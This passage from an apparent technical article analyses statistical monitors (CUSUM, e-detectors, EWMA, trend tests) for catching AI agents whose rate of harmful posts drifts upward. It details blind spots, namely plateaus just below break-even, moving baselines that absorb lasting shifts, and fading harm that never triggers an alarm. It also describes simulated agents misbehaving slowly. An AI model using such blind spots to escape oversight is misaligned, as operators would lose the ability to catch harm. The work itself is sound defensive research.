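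An early change is hard for both procedures to detect because the statistic starts at its lowest value. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, mention a remedy called a head start, which sets $R_0$ above zero. Suppose the operator of the posting agent sets $R_0$ to 1,000 with a threshold of 10,000. If the rate is 6% from the first monitored post, the statistic has to grow only tenfold, which takes about 86 posts instead of 344. But the guaranteed ARL drops to 9,000, and up to one unchanged agent in ten may set off an alarm almost immediately. This tradeoff can be worthwhile where restarting an agent is easy.

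### Doing without known distributions

All these calculations assume that the operator knows both distributions, which is unrealistic for graded scores. Most posts may score near zero on toxicity and a few much higher, and a chart designed for normally distributed data can perform poorly on such skewed data. In the simulations in *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009), a conventional CUSUM had an ARL well above its target of 200 when the data were skewed to the right. A chart with too long an ARL detects drift more slowly than it needs to.

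An e-detector avoids the problem. It is a running measure of evidence $M_t$ whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected stopping time, if nothing has changed. For scores between 0 and 1 whose normal mean is at most $\mu_0$, Ram and Ramdas use a version equivalent to

$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\bigl(1 + \lambda\,(s_t - \mu_0)\bigr), \qquad M_0 = 0,$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/\mu_0$. One can read it as a betting game. Before each post a new player joins with one unit of money, and all the players bet that the post will be more harmful than $\mu_0$. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet, and $M_t$ is the money they hold together.

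As long as the expected score is no higher than $\mu_0$, the players don't profit from their bets on average. Their money then grows on average by at most the one unit each newcomer brings, so after $t$ posts they hold at most $t$ units on average. Suppose the operator raises an alarm once their total, $M$, reaches $A$ units. The expected value of $M$ at the alarm is at least $A$ and at most the expected number of posts up to the alarm, so that expected number is also at least $A$. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) uses this argument to prove the ARL guarantee for every e-detector.

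The proof requires only that the conditional mean of the next score, its average given the past, is always at most $\mu_0$. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter because the bet is linear in $s_t$, so its expected payoff depends only on the mean. The scores may also depend on each other, and their mean may vary as long as it doesn't exceed $\mu_0$. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose form varied over eight seasons. They assumed only that the team's average points margin per game was at most −1 before the change and that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

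For harmful-or-not flags with $\lambda = 2.04$, a harmful post multiplies the posting agent's total by 3 and a harmless one by 0.959, exactly as in the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for a change from 2% to 6%. Choosing $\lambda$ still requires a guess about the rate after the change. If the rate rises only to 4%, this detector takes an estimated 2,340 posts to raise an alarm (9.21 divided by the average evidence per post), twice as many as one with the right $\lambda$. If it rises to 3.5%, the average evidence per post is slightly negative, so the total reaches the threshold only through chance runs of harmful posts. Even then, alarms come far sooner than false alarms, which are at least 10,000 posts apart on average.

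The usual solution is to run several values of $\lambda$ side by side and average their totals, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Suppose there are ten equally weighted values and one suits the true rate. In the worst case, the other nine add almost nothing to the average, so the total for that one value has to reach 100,000. The delay is then about 430 posts for a jump to 6% and 1,450 for a jump to 4%. Ram and Ramdas prove that a suitable mixture achieves the shortest possible delay in the limit of large ARLs, whatever the distribution after the change. Unlike the ARL guarantee, this result assumes independent scores.

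An ARL is an average, though, and gives little information about when false alarms occur. A detector that raises an alarm at the first post in 99% of runs, and at the millionth post in the rest, has an ARL of about 10,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore also limits the chance of a false alarm by fixed times. E-detectors satisfy such a limit automatically. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ observations is at most $m/A$. With a threshold of $A = 10{,}000$, an unchanged agent has at most a 10% chance of triggering an alarm in its first 1,000 posts.

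An operator can even limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm by giving later players less starting money, so that the total never exceeds one unit. Shin and colleagues note that the detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For the posting agent, the delay would be at least 258 posts longer for a change at post 1,000 than for one at the start.

### When rounds are correlated

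Agents' scores are rarely independent. Suppose that harmful posts always come in pairs, for example because an agent that sneers once sneers again in its next post. The overall rate is still 2%, but each pair adds 2.2 to the CUSUM at once. For $b = 9.21$, the ARL guaranteed by the simple argument falls from 10,000 posts to about 110. For the sharper threshold of 5.3, the true ARL falls from above 10,000 posts to between 1,000 and 5,000.

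Engineers know this problem well. Polunchenko and Raghavan cite many studies in which Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts designed for independent data led to seriously misleading conclusions on correlated data. Their own model is the first-order autoregression

$$X_t = \mu + \varphi X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varphi$ is the correlation between neighbouring observations and $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise. The common remedy is to estimate $\varphi$ and monitor the residuals $X_t - \varphi X_{t-1}$, which are independent again. This restores the false-alarm rate but not the speed. For a given shift in the mean and a given spread of the scores, correlated data carry only $(1-\varphi)/(1+\varphi)$ times as much evidence as independent data. With a correlation of 0.5, that is a third, so the delay triples.

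A more serious drawback of residuals is that they can look normal while an agent in a feedback loop gets worse. Xie suggests that a monitor for language models should look for a change in the distribution of scores given the past. In a frozen agent, however, that distribution may stay the same while harm grows through the context, and a model that predicts each score from the previous ones will predict the growth too. An e-detector with a fixed $\mu_0$ avoids this problem because it compares each score with the round-zero level rather than with a forecast.

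The e-detector also has a weakness, because its bound on the expected score must hold after every possible history. Pairs of sneers violate the bound, since after the first sneer the expected score of the next post is 1, far above 0.02. If the clustering stays within rounds, the operator can score whole rounds instead, with $s_t$ as the share of harmful posts in round $t$. Given the earlier rounds, the expected share is still 2%. A threshold of 500 then guarantees an ARL of 500 rounds, or 10,000 posts, however the posts within a round depend on each other. With $\lambda = 30$ and independent posts after the change, a jump to 6% takes about 14 rounds to detect. The CUSUM with its guaranteed threshold takes 17 rounds. The e-detector is faster because its guarantee now counts rounds and is less conservative.

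Clustering across rounds is harder to handle. Suppose that feedback sometimes pushes the harm rate up to 4% for a single round, after which the agent settles down. Although this is not drift, the operator would have to raise $\mu_0$ to 4% to keep the guarantee. With a threshold of 10,000 posts, the delay in detecting a lasting jump to 6% would then grow from 17 rounds to about 100. Alternatively, the operator could model the dependence. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* includes a detector for sequences of two states, such as harmful and harmless, in which each state depends on the one before. It raises an alarm when the probabilities of moving between the states change, so it tolerates a stable tendency for harmful posts to come in pairs. Agents normally have longer memory than this, which would need a richer model.

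### When the baseline is wrong

The value of $\mu_0$ has to come from somewhere, and for rare harm even a large sample pins it down poorly. If the true rate is 2%, then 1,000 round-zero posts contain about 20 harmful ones, and the estimate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / 1000} = 0.44 \text{ percentage points}.$$

About 15% of such samples would put the rate at 1.5% or lower. With $\mu_0 = 1.5\%$ and $\lambda = 2.04$, the players in the betting game make a profit of 1% per post even though nothing has changed. The upper limit on the chance of an early false alarm then reaches 100% after about 460 posts instead of 10,000.

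Gandy and Kvaløy show the effect on a CUSUM. In their example, the ARL would be 100 if the operator knew the true mean. When they estimated the mean from past observations, the ARL varied considerably from one sample to the next, even with samples of 1,000. Despite this variation, the average ARL over many samples can look fine or even improve, because a baseline that is too high lengthens the ARL far more than one that is too low shortens it. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) similarly notes that estimated limits can cause more early false alarms even where the ARL goes up. An operator will keep using one baseline, perhaps for many agents at once, so the relevant figure is the ARL with that baseline.

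Gandy and Kvaløy use resampling to decide how far to raise the threshold. They draw many artificial samples from the past data and re-estimate the baseline from each. They know which distribution produced these samples, so they can calculate how far the threshold chosen from each sample falls short of the one it needs. They raise the real threshold by enough to cover, say, 90% of these shortfalls. The ARL is then at least as long as intended in about 90% of applications, and they found the added delay modest.

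With an e-detector, the operator can simply set $\mu_0$ above the estimate. A margin of 1.645 standard errors leaves a risk of roughly 5% that the true rate is higher still. These are the approximate delays for the posting agent if the sample shows exactly 2%, the rate jumps to 6% and the threshold is 10,000:

| Round-zero posts | Standard error (points) | $\mu_0$ | Delay (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
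| 1,000 | 0.44 | 2.73% | 30 |
| 4,000 | 0.22 | 2.36% | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 2.23% | 21 |
| rate known exactly | 0 | 2.00% | 17 |

Increasing the number of posts from 1,000 to 4,000 saves seven rounds, and adding another 6,000 saves only two more. Since round-zero posts come from restarts and need not be published, a few thousand of them are usually worth generating.

Sample-size advice from other fields can be too optimistic here. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends at least 100 reference samples of five measurements each for a chart that monitors variance. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports that a CUSUM chart for short production runs, set up with only 25 reference samples, had run lengths of about 24 to 31 against a target of 30. But each of those measurements is continuous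 and carries information, whereas 98 of 100 posts only confirm that harm is rare.

The same caution applies to the method in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the known mean with the average of a calibration set. Its e-detector learns from the stream what kind of change to bet on. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ARL guarantee holds as the calibration set grows, assuming independent observations, and found 30 calibration items sufficient in tests on text and images. In the tests where they created the shift, the feature that changed was already present in 17% to 52% of items. At a 2% harm rate, however, a calibration set of 30 posts would contain no harmful posts more than half the time.

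Updating the baseline during monitoring, as many Page-Hinkley implementations do, creates a different error, which is worst for early changes. Suppose the posting agent's rate jumps to 6% after 100 posts. The running average starts to climb towards 6%, and with an allowance of two points the test's sum stops rising after another 100 posts. By then it has risen by only 0.8 on average, while a guaranteed ARL of 10,000 posts requires a limit of about 7 with a fixed baseline. If the jump comes after 1,000 posts, the sum peaks at 7.7, just above that limit.

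*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* describes detectors that need no baseline. They compare the stream with every candidate distribution and raise an alarm only when no single one fits the whole stream. They suit an agent whose history before monitoring is unknown, provided that it behaves normally for a while after monitoring starts. If the harm rate jumps before the first monitored post, a single distribution fits the whole stream, and these detectors cannot distinguish the agent from one that has always been that harmful.

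## Slow escalation in theory and simulation

The 17-round delay for the posting agent assumes that the harm rate jumps from 2% to 6%, the change its CUSUM targets. If the rate climbs gradually instead, it first passes through values that the CUSUM treats as evidence against a change.

### Evidence that starts at 3.65%

A harmful post adds 1.099 to the sum and a harmless one subtracts 0.042. At a harm rate $p$, the average change per post is therefore

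$$1.099\,p - 0.042\,(1-p) \approx 1.14\,(p - 0.0365).$$

When the agent's rate of harmful posts is below 3.65%, this average is negative and the sum keeps falling back to zero, even though the agent may be publishing almost twice as many harmful posts as at round zero. At 3.65%, the true distribution of posts is equally close to that of a 2% agent and that of a 6% agent, as measured by the KL divergence from the true distribution to each.

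If the rate climbs by 0.2 points a round, it passes 3.65% after about 8 rounds. From then on the sum rises a little faster every round. After $s$ more rounds it stands at about

$$20 \times 1.14 \times 0.002 \times \frac{s^2}{2} = 0.0228\,s^2,$$

which reaches the threshold of 9.21 at $s = 20$. The alarm thus comes about 28 rounds after the onset, when the harm rate is near 7.7%.

This calculation replaces the evidence in each round with its average. In real streams, the detection time will vary around the result by several rounds. The mean detection time is probably somewhat earlier than round 28, because resetting the sum at zero limits chance falls but not chance rises.

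Detection takes two thirds longer than for a jump, but the damage is similar. By round 28 the agent has published about 16 more harmful posts than it would have at the old rate, compared with 14 for the jump, because most of the extra rounds fall early in the climb. A ramp half as steep takes 45 rounds to detect and leads to about 20 extra harmful posts. A steady climb is therefore a moderate problem for this detector, as long as the climb continues.

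### A rise that stops too soon

A rate that climbs and then levels off below 3.65% is harder to detect. At 3.5% the sum tends slightly downward, and only a chance cluster of harmful posts can carry it over the threshold. The average wait for an alarm is then about 2,800 posts, or 140 rounds, according to a random-walk estimate that allows for such clusters. At 3% the wait is about 10,000 posts, or 500 rounds, which is as long as the ARL that the threshold guarantees. The true ARL at this threshold is above 500,000 posts, so an alarm would still be much stronger evidence of a changed agent than of an unchanged one, but monitoring is of little use to an operator who has to wait 500 rounds for it.

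The theory behind these numbers comes from work on a different problem. Agents often store answers so that they need not reason them out again, and a stored answer goes stale when the facts change. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, studied the counters that decide when to drop such an answer. They show that every counter with a reset at zero is a CUSUM for one particular change, whether or not its designer had that change in mind. For a CUSUM with likelihood-ratio weights, let $A$ be the ARL, and let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and standard deviation of the evidence per observation after the change. Their theorem then gives a delay of approximately

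- $\log A / \mu_1$ if $\mu_1$ is positive;
- $(\log A)^2 / \sigma_1^2$ if $\mu_1$ is zero;
- a multiple of $A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, if $\mu_1$ is negative.

The result assumes independent observations and large $A$. For the posting agent, $\gamma$ is about 0.35 at a plateau of 3%, so each tenfold increase in the ARL eventually multiplies the delay by about 2.2. After a jump to 6%, the same increase adds only 86 posts to the delay. Strict limits on false alarms therefore add little delay in detecting the change that the designer expected, but a lot in detecting a much smaller one.

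A counter that adds one point per failure and subtracts one per success can implicitly target a failure rate far from the likely one. If a sound memory fails 5% of the time, this counter is the right detector for a rise to 95%. After a rise to 25%, which is a more likely result of a partial change in the facts, its sum tends downward. In an exact calculation by Zhou, Rong and colleagues, weighting a failure seven times as heavily as a success made detection 5.7 times faster at an ARL of about 160,000 uses.

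They also replayed 156 stale memories from tests with five open language models. Counters imitating two published memory systems still had about half of these memories in use at the end, compared with 2% for a CUSUM with suitable weights. The counters had no reset, so a later failure had to cancel each success from before the change. The missing reset probably did more damage than the wrong target, because most of these memories had become almost entirely wrong.

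### Smaller targets and several targets

One remedy is to target a smaller rise. With a target of 4%, a harmful post adds 0.693 and a harmless one subtracts 0.021, which lowers the break-even rate to 2.89%. Another remedy is to use a mixture of several targets, like the one for e-detectors. Shin and colleagues prove that this keeps the ARL guarantee. The table gives approximate delays in rounds, all with a guaranteed ARL of 10,000 posts. The mixture has ten equally weighted targets, including 3%, 3.5% and 6%, and its delays assume that only the most suitable target contributes.

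| Detector | Jump to 6% | Ramp of 0.2 points a round | Plateau at 3.5% | Plateau at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, target 6% | 17 | 28 | 140 | 490 |
| CUSUM, target 4% | 21 | 30 | 90 | 230 |
| Mixture of ten targets | 22 | 31 | 115 | 240 |

The plateau columns count from the moment the rate levels off and allow for chance fluctuations, which matter most near the break-even rate. The other two columns use averages only.

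A smaller target barely changes how long it takes to detect the steady ramp. Evidence starts to accumulate earlier, after about four rounds instead of eight, but it accumulates more slowly, and the two effects nearly cancel. The best single target for this ramp is about 5.5%, which saves less than a tenth of a round over 6%. On the plateaus, however, the smaller target shortens the wait by a third or more. The mixture is almost as good there and doesn't require guessing the right target, so it is the better default for an operator who cannot tell how far harm will rise.

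The plateaus are slow to detect whatever target the CUSUM is built for. One built for a rise to exactly 3.5% would also need about 90 rounds, during which the agent would publish some 27 extra harmful posts. Each post provides little evidence, 0.0047 on average, which is less than a fifth of what a post provides after a jump to 6%. Faster detection would require more posts to score or a more informative score.

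The targets can have different weights. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* describes a version that runs one CUSUM for each possible change $\theta$ and gives each CUSUM the threshold $b - \log p_\theta$, where the weights $p_\theta$ add up to one. A target with twice the weight of another gets a threshold 0.69 lower. An operator who mainly fears small, lasting rises can shift weight to the small targets and accept a slightly longer delay in detecting jumps.

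The target can also be estimated from the data. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) estimates the distribution after the change from a window of recent scores and inserts it into the usual CUSUM formula. This takes little computation, but the estimate is noisy when harm is rare. A window of 200 posts from an agent with a 3.5% rate contains seven harmful posts on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the estimated rate will often lie anywhere between 2.2% and 4.8%. A longer window reduces the noise but makes the estimate lag further behind a rate that is still rising.

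### Smoothing a rising rate

An EWMA needs no target, but its smoothing weight $r$ plays a similar role. On a steady ramp, the smoothed rate eventually lags the true one by $(1-r)/r$ rounds. With $r = 0.1$ that is nine rounds, or 1.8 points for the posting agent. If the operator sets the limit three standard deviations above the baseline, at about 4.2%, the smoothed rate crosses it around round 18 or 19. The CUSUM takes 28 rounds with its guaranteed threshold, but that threshold is very cautious. A fairer comparison uses the sharper threshold of 5.3, with which the CUSUM takes between 23 and 24 rounds. It would take a simulation to find out how much of the EWMA's lead remains at an equal ARL.

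There is some theoretical support for smoothing when the size of the change is uncertain. Han and Tsung (2004) studied a chart that applies many smoothing weights at once in *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison with the optimal EWMA*. In the limit of very large ARLs, this chart detects a lasting shift faster than a CUSUM unless the shift is between 0.78 and 1.38 times the CUSUM's target shift. If the same factors held for the posting agent, the CUSUM would be faster only for rises of about 3.1 to 5.5 points.

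Smoothed charts also hardly respond to very slow drift. In 1991 F. F. Gan calculated run lengths for three EWMA charts with an ARL of 500, some of which are reproduced in R Documentation's *xDewma.arl*, the manual page of a program for such calculations. When the mean rises by 0.0001 noise standard deviations per observation, the average time to an alarm falls only to between 424 and 482 observations. The posting agent's ramp is more than 600 times steeper relative to its noise, so detection within a few dozen rounds is realistic.

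### Tests for a trend

A test can also look for the slope itself. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, assume normally distributed scores $y_i$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After time $k$ the mean rises by $c$ per observation. Up to time $t$, the evidence for such a slope is

$$\ell(k,t,c) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=k+1}^{t}\left[\,2c\,(y_i-\mu)(i-k) - c^2(i-k)^2\,\right].$$

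The factor $(i-k)$ gives recent scores more weight than those just after the assumed onset, when the slope has hardly moved the mean. The slope is usually unknown, so a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test finds the best-fitting slope for every possible onset $k$ and raises an alarm when the largest resulting likelihood ratio exceeds the threshold.

Because the shift grows in proportion to time, the evidence per observation grows with its square and the total with its cube. For a single stream, Cao and colleagues' approximation for the average delay reduces to

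$$\left(\frac{6\,b\,\sigma^2}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

An eightfold threshold thus only doubles the delay, while for a jump it would multiply the delay by eight.

Cao and colleagues warn against the shortcut of subtracting each score from the next. This turns a slope into a constant shift, which an ordinary CUSUM could detect, but it also doubles the variance of the noise. For the posting agent, the differences between neighbouring rounds average 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the trend is almost invisible in them.

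How much a trend test can gain follows from a more general result. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, allow the distribution to keep moving after the change-point. Let $g(n)$ be the total expected evidence in the first $n$ observations after it. They prove that for large ARLs no detector's worst-case average delay can be much shorter than the $n$ at which

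$$g(n) = \log \mathrm{ARL}.$$

If every observation carries the same evidence, this is Lorden's bound. On the ramp of 0.2 points a round, $g$ reaches 9.21 after about 27 rounds. The CUSUM with a 6% target takes 28, so even a test designed with the slope known in advance would save only about one round. At a quarter of that slope, the figures are 66 and 73 rounds. A ramp spends many rounds at rates near 6%, where the ordinary CUSUM works well.

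Exponential growth is even easier to detect. In Liang and colleagues' example, the mean grows by a fixed factor at every step, and the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. If the posting agent's harm rate rose by a tenth of its current value each round, the bound would be about 18 rounds and the ordinary CUSUM would take about 19. By then the rate would already be above 11%.

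The theory also covers changes that fade. If the evidence per observation shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, the total evidence grows only like $\log n$, and detection becomes extremely slow. An agent that misbehaves for a while and then slowly recovers may therefore never trigger an alarm. An operator who cares about lasting drift can tolerate this, but the harm done before the agent recovers goes unreported.

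A trend test takes more computation than a CUSUM because it cannot summarize past scores in one number. Liang and colleagues give an example with exponential growth in which the first three scores are 1, 0 and 10. After two scores, the most plausible onset is the second. The third score is high enough to move it back to the first. A detector that had already discarded the first score could not make this correction. In practice, Liang and colleagues search only a window of recent onsets, which has to be longer than the expected delay. For the posting agent, that means keeping at least 30 rounds of scores, which is a manageable number.

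Zou, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts*, compared five charts on linear trends, including an EWMA, a CUSUM and two GLR tests. In the limit of large ARLs, the GLR test for a linear trend performed best overall. In simulations with ARLs of practical size, the chart with many smoothing weights also gave balanced protection against drifts of different sizes. Neither finding contradicts the small gain calculated for the posting agent, because its CUSUM happens to have nearly the best target for that slope. A GLR test does not depend on having a well-chosen target.

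The greater benefit of a drift test may come after the alarm, when it helps establish when the drift began and how steep it is. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring* notes that a GLR chart for drift needs no tuning and immediately provides estimates of the onset and slope. In Cao and colleagues' simulated data from aircraft engines as they wore, a CUSUM for sudden shifts rose reasonably fast but could not date the onset accurately, while the trend test could. An operator can use a good estimate of the onset to decide which of an agent's memory entries or feedback to inspect first.

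### When the cost of delay compounds

So far each extra post before the alarm has counted the same. Side effects can be worse than that. A harmful post may enter the agent's memory as an example of success, or other agents may copy it, so that the tenth round of delay does more damage than the first. Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, replaced the ordinary delay $d$ with the cost

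$$\frac{\beta^{d} - 1}{\beta - 1},$$

where $\beta > 1$ is the factor by which the cost of one more observation grows each time. With $\beta = 1.01$ per post, the cost grows by about 22% a round. Doubling the delay from 344 to 688 posts then multiplies the total by about 32 instead of two. Beibel (2000), in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*, describes the penalty as suited to losses that grow exponentially after the change.

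The optimal detector is a CUSUM with one addition. As *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* presents it, the statistic becomes

$$W_t = \max\{0, W_{t-1}\} + \log\frac{f_1(s_t)}{f_0(s_t)} + \log\beta,$$

so every observation adds the constant $\log \beta$, whatever its score. With $\beta = 1.01$ this constant is 0.00995, and the posting agent's break-even rate falls from 3.65% to about 2.8%. A plateau at 3.5% now pushes the sum upward on average. The operator has to raise the threshold to keep the same ARL, which takes back part of this advantage.

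The ordinary CUSUM already minimizes worst-case average delay, so the modified rule cannot improve on it by that measure. The modified rule can make very long delays rarer, and these dominate the total under an exponential penalty for delay. Poor found that the ordinary CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule under this penalty. The formula requires a value for $\beta$, which the experiments with agents do not provide. In practice, $\beta$ also has an upper limit of about 1.019. An unchanged posting agent lowers the ordinary sum by 0.0189 per post on average, so above this limit the sum would rise even without a change, and a long ARL would require an enormous threshold.

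The penalty describes the consequences of waiting and does not describe how the harm score behaves. Harm can compound while the score stays at 6% if the damage spreads outside the stream the operator monitors. It therefore makes sense to choose the target based on the expected scores and $\beta$ based on the expected consequences.

### Baselines that move with the agent

Every detector so far compares the scores with a fixed baseline. Agents that learn are supposed to change, so a fixed baseline may cause repeated false alarms. In May 2026, Helm and colleagues studied this problem in a simulated group of five agents based on GPT-4o mini.

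The agents answered 50 questions from a memory of stored answers. Forty questions had permanent answers, while the correct answer to each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing per iteration. Every agent began with the answers to its own share of the questions and could learn the rest only from other agents. In each iteration, an agent asked another agent five questions and stored the useful replies. Agents that kept the first answer they had learned soon dropped to chance accuracy, about 20%, on the changing questions. Agents that preferred recent answers did much better, so an agent in this environment has to keep changing its answers to remain useful.

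Helm and colleagues monitored the behaviour of the whole group with a single number. They converted the answers into numerical vectors, measured how far apart the agents' answers were at different times, and condensed those distances into one coordinate for each iteration. On it they placed a Shewhart chart with limits at

$$\hat\mu \pm k\,\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation in a reference window. For the fixed limits the window covered iterations 100 to 300. For the moving limits it always covered the latest 200 iterations.

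With fixed limits, the group gradually drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms. The drift in this test came from ordinary learning, so all of these alarms were false for the experimenters' purposes. The group stayed mostly within the limits when they were allowed to move.

They then repeated the simulation 100 times for each of three conditions: no misbehaving agent, one that changed quickly and one that changed slowly. They recorded how often the moving chart raised an alarm with $k$ at 2, 3 and 5. Calling a language model in several hundred simulations would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple rule that looked up stored answers. In a direct comparison, the group developed similarly with the rule and with the model. Deliberate changes set off fewer alarms when they were slow. Because these runs simulate another simulation, they are better evidence for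 the direction of the effect than for any particular alarm rate.

### Absorption after one window

A short lemma in the same paper explains why moving limits miss lasting changes. Suppose the monitored number shifts by $\delta$ at some moment and stays there, and the window contains $w$ observations. After $j$ further observations, a fraction $j/w$ of the window comes from after the shift, so the reference mean has moved by about $\delta j/w$. The chart then responds only to the remaining difference of

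$$\left(1 - \frac{j}{w}\right)\delta.$$

Once $j$ reaches $w$, the difference is zero. The chart compares the latest value with the window's mean and standard deviation, and adding the same amount to the latest value and to every value in the window does not change that comparison. From then on, the probability of an alarm equals the false-alarm probability, however large the shift was.

The proof requires independent observations and a shift that leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. Harm counts violate the second condition because their variation increases with the rate, but absorption works almost as well for them. In the posting example with $k = 3$, a chart that has settled on a 2% rate raises an alarm at three or more harmful posts in a round, which happens in 0.7% of rounds. Once it has settled on 6%, it raises an alarm at five or more, which happens in 0.6% of rounds, so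 alarms are about as rare at the tripled harm rate as they were before.

Under the lemma, the chart can still catch the shift for a period. Just after a jump to 6%, 11.5% of the posting agent's rounds contain three or more harmful posts. With a window of 200 rounds, the limit hardly moves at first, and about nine in ten such jumps would cause an alarm within 20 rounds. An operator who dismisses that alarm as bad luck may not get many more.

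When the rate of harmful posts rises steadily, the mean of a sliding reference window lags behind it by a constant amount, because the data in a window of $w$ rounds are on average $(w+1)/2$ rounds old. If the posting agent's rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a round and the window covers 20 rounds, the current rate stays about 2.1 points above the reference mean, whether it has reached 5% or 15%. The share of harmful posts in a single round has a standard deviation of 3.1 points at the start and more later, so a Shewhart chart is unlikely to detect the difference.

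Replacing the Shewhart chart with a CUSUM helps only partly because, as Helm and colleagues point out, the moving baseline, not the charted statistic, absorbs the shift. A CUSUM with a moving baseline keeps the evidence it gathered while the shift was entering the window, which a Shewhart chart would discard, but it gains no more once the shift fills the window. The window-limited CUSUM described above re-estimates what harm looks like after the change but keeps its baseline fixed, so a lasting rise continues to add evidence.

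### Legitimate learning against slow harm

Helm and colleagues state the resulting trade-off as a theorem about two kinds of monitor. A monitor with a fixed baseline can detect slow harm, but it also raises alarms when agents legitimately learn something that moves the score far enough. One with a moving baseline tolerates learning but can miss slow harm. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can tolerate all legitimate change and also catch every adversary.

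Even for the two monitors in the theorem, how severe the trade-off is depends on the score. The coordinate in the simulation responded to any change in the answers, good or bad, whereas a side-effect score responds to fewer kinds of change. Learning today's share prices should not make an agent more insulting, and if its toxicity rises anyway, the operator will want to know. A fixed baseline should therefore cause fewer false alarms with a harm score than it did in the simulation, although no experiment here has measured how many fewer.

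Some legitimate changes affect harm scores. An agent that starts writing about a war will use more words that a toxicity classifier penalizes, even if it is as polite as before. The operator can then sample a new round-zero baseline on the new topic. This baseline reflects the new task but none of the agent's accumulated feedback, so it cannot hide a slow rise caused by that feedback.

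## Theory for many agents: false alarms across parallel runs

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of the posting agent in parallel, each with its own memory and detector. Together they publish 20,000 posts a round. If each detector has an ARL of 10,000 posts, the operator can expect up to about two false alarms every round.

Such counts are possible from the first round on. For an e-detector with threshold $A$, the chance of a false alarm in the first $m$ posts is still at most $m/A$. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that this bound holds even if the operator decides when to stop while watching the data, where $m$ is then the expected number of posts up to that point. Summed over 1,000 unchanged agents with $A = 10{,}000$, the bound allows at most $2n$ false alarms on average in the first $n$ rounds. Shiryaev-Roberts detectors come fairly close to this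 limit because their true ARL is between 10,000 and 30,000 posts. CUSUMs with the guaranteed threshold have an ARL above 500,000 posts and produce fewer than one false alarm in 25 rounds.

Two false alarms a round are a problem mainly because true alarms are rare. If ten agents drift over 50 rounds, Shiryaev-Roberts detectors will raise between 30 and 100 false alarms alongside the ten true ones, so at least three quarters of the agents on the operator's list will not have drifted.

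The simplest remedy is to raise each ARL a thousandfold, to 10 million posts. The guaranteed threshold then rises from 9.2 to 16.1, and the delay from 344 to about 603 posts, or from 17 rounds to 30. A drifting agent publishes about 24 extra harmful posts before the alarm instead of 14. The added delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so going from 1,000 agents to a million would add another 258 posts. With the sharper CUSUM bound for independent posts, a threshold of 12.2 is enough for 1,000 agents, and the delay is about 23 rounds.

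### Has anything changed?

Sometimes the operator only needs to know whether anything has changed, for instance after an update to the model that all the agents use. The detector can then pool evidence across agents, even when it is too weak to show that any particular agent has changed.

Suppose the update raises every agent's harm rate from 2% to 2.5%. Even a CUSUM designed for exactly this rise needs about 15,600 posts to detect it. One agent takes 780 rounds to write that many, but 1,000 agents write them in less than one round. Monitoring the total number of harmful posts across all agents therefore works very well for a small change that affects every agent.

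The total number of harmful posts across all agents is nearly useless for detecting drift when few agents change. If one agent's rate of harmful posts rises from 2% to 6%, it adds an average of 0.8 harmful posts a round to a total of about 400, which has a standard deviation of about 20.

The statistician Yajun Mei proposed running a CUSUM for each agent and adding up the 1,000 sums. The resets limit the noise from unchanged agents but don't remove it. For the posting agents, the sums from unchanged agents total around 680, with a standard deviation of around 32, while a changed agent adds 0.53 a round to the total.

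Another way to pool is to average the e-detectors, which keeps the ARL guarantee, as Shin and colleagues proved for mixtures of targets. A threshold of 10,000 for the average therefore guarantees an ARL of 10,000 posts per agent. The table gives rough detection delays, in rounds, when some agents jump to 6%. The chart for the total is tuned to the exact rise, and the sum of CUSUMs raises an alarm when it reaches four standard deviations above its normal level.

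| Changed agents | Total of harmful posts | Sum of CUSUMs | Average of e-detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 240 | 30 |
| 10 | 110 | 24 | 26 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| 1,000 | under 1 | under 1 | 17 |

The last two columns differ because a CUSUM is the logarithm of the evidence for a change. Adding CUSUMs therefore multiplies the evidence from different agents, which is the right way to combine independent observations and detects change very quickly when many agents are affected. Averaging e-detectors only adds the evidence, so it gains little speed when more agents change, but it remains valid when the agents are not independent.

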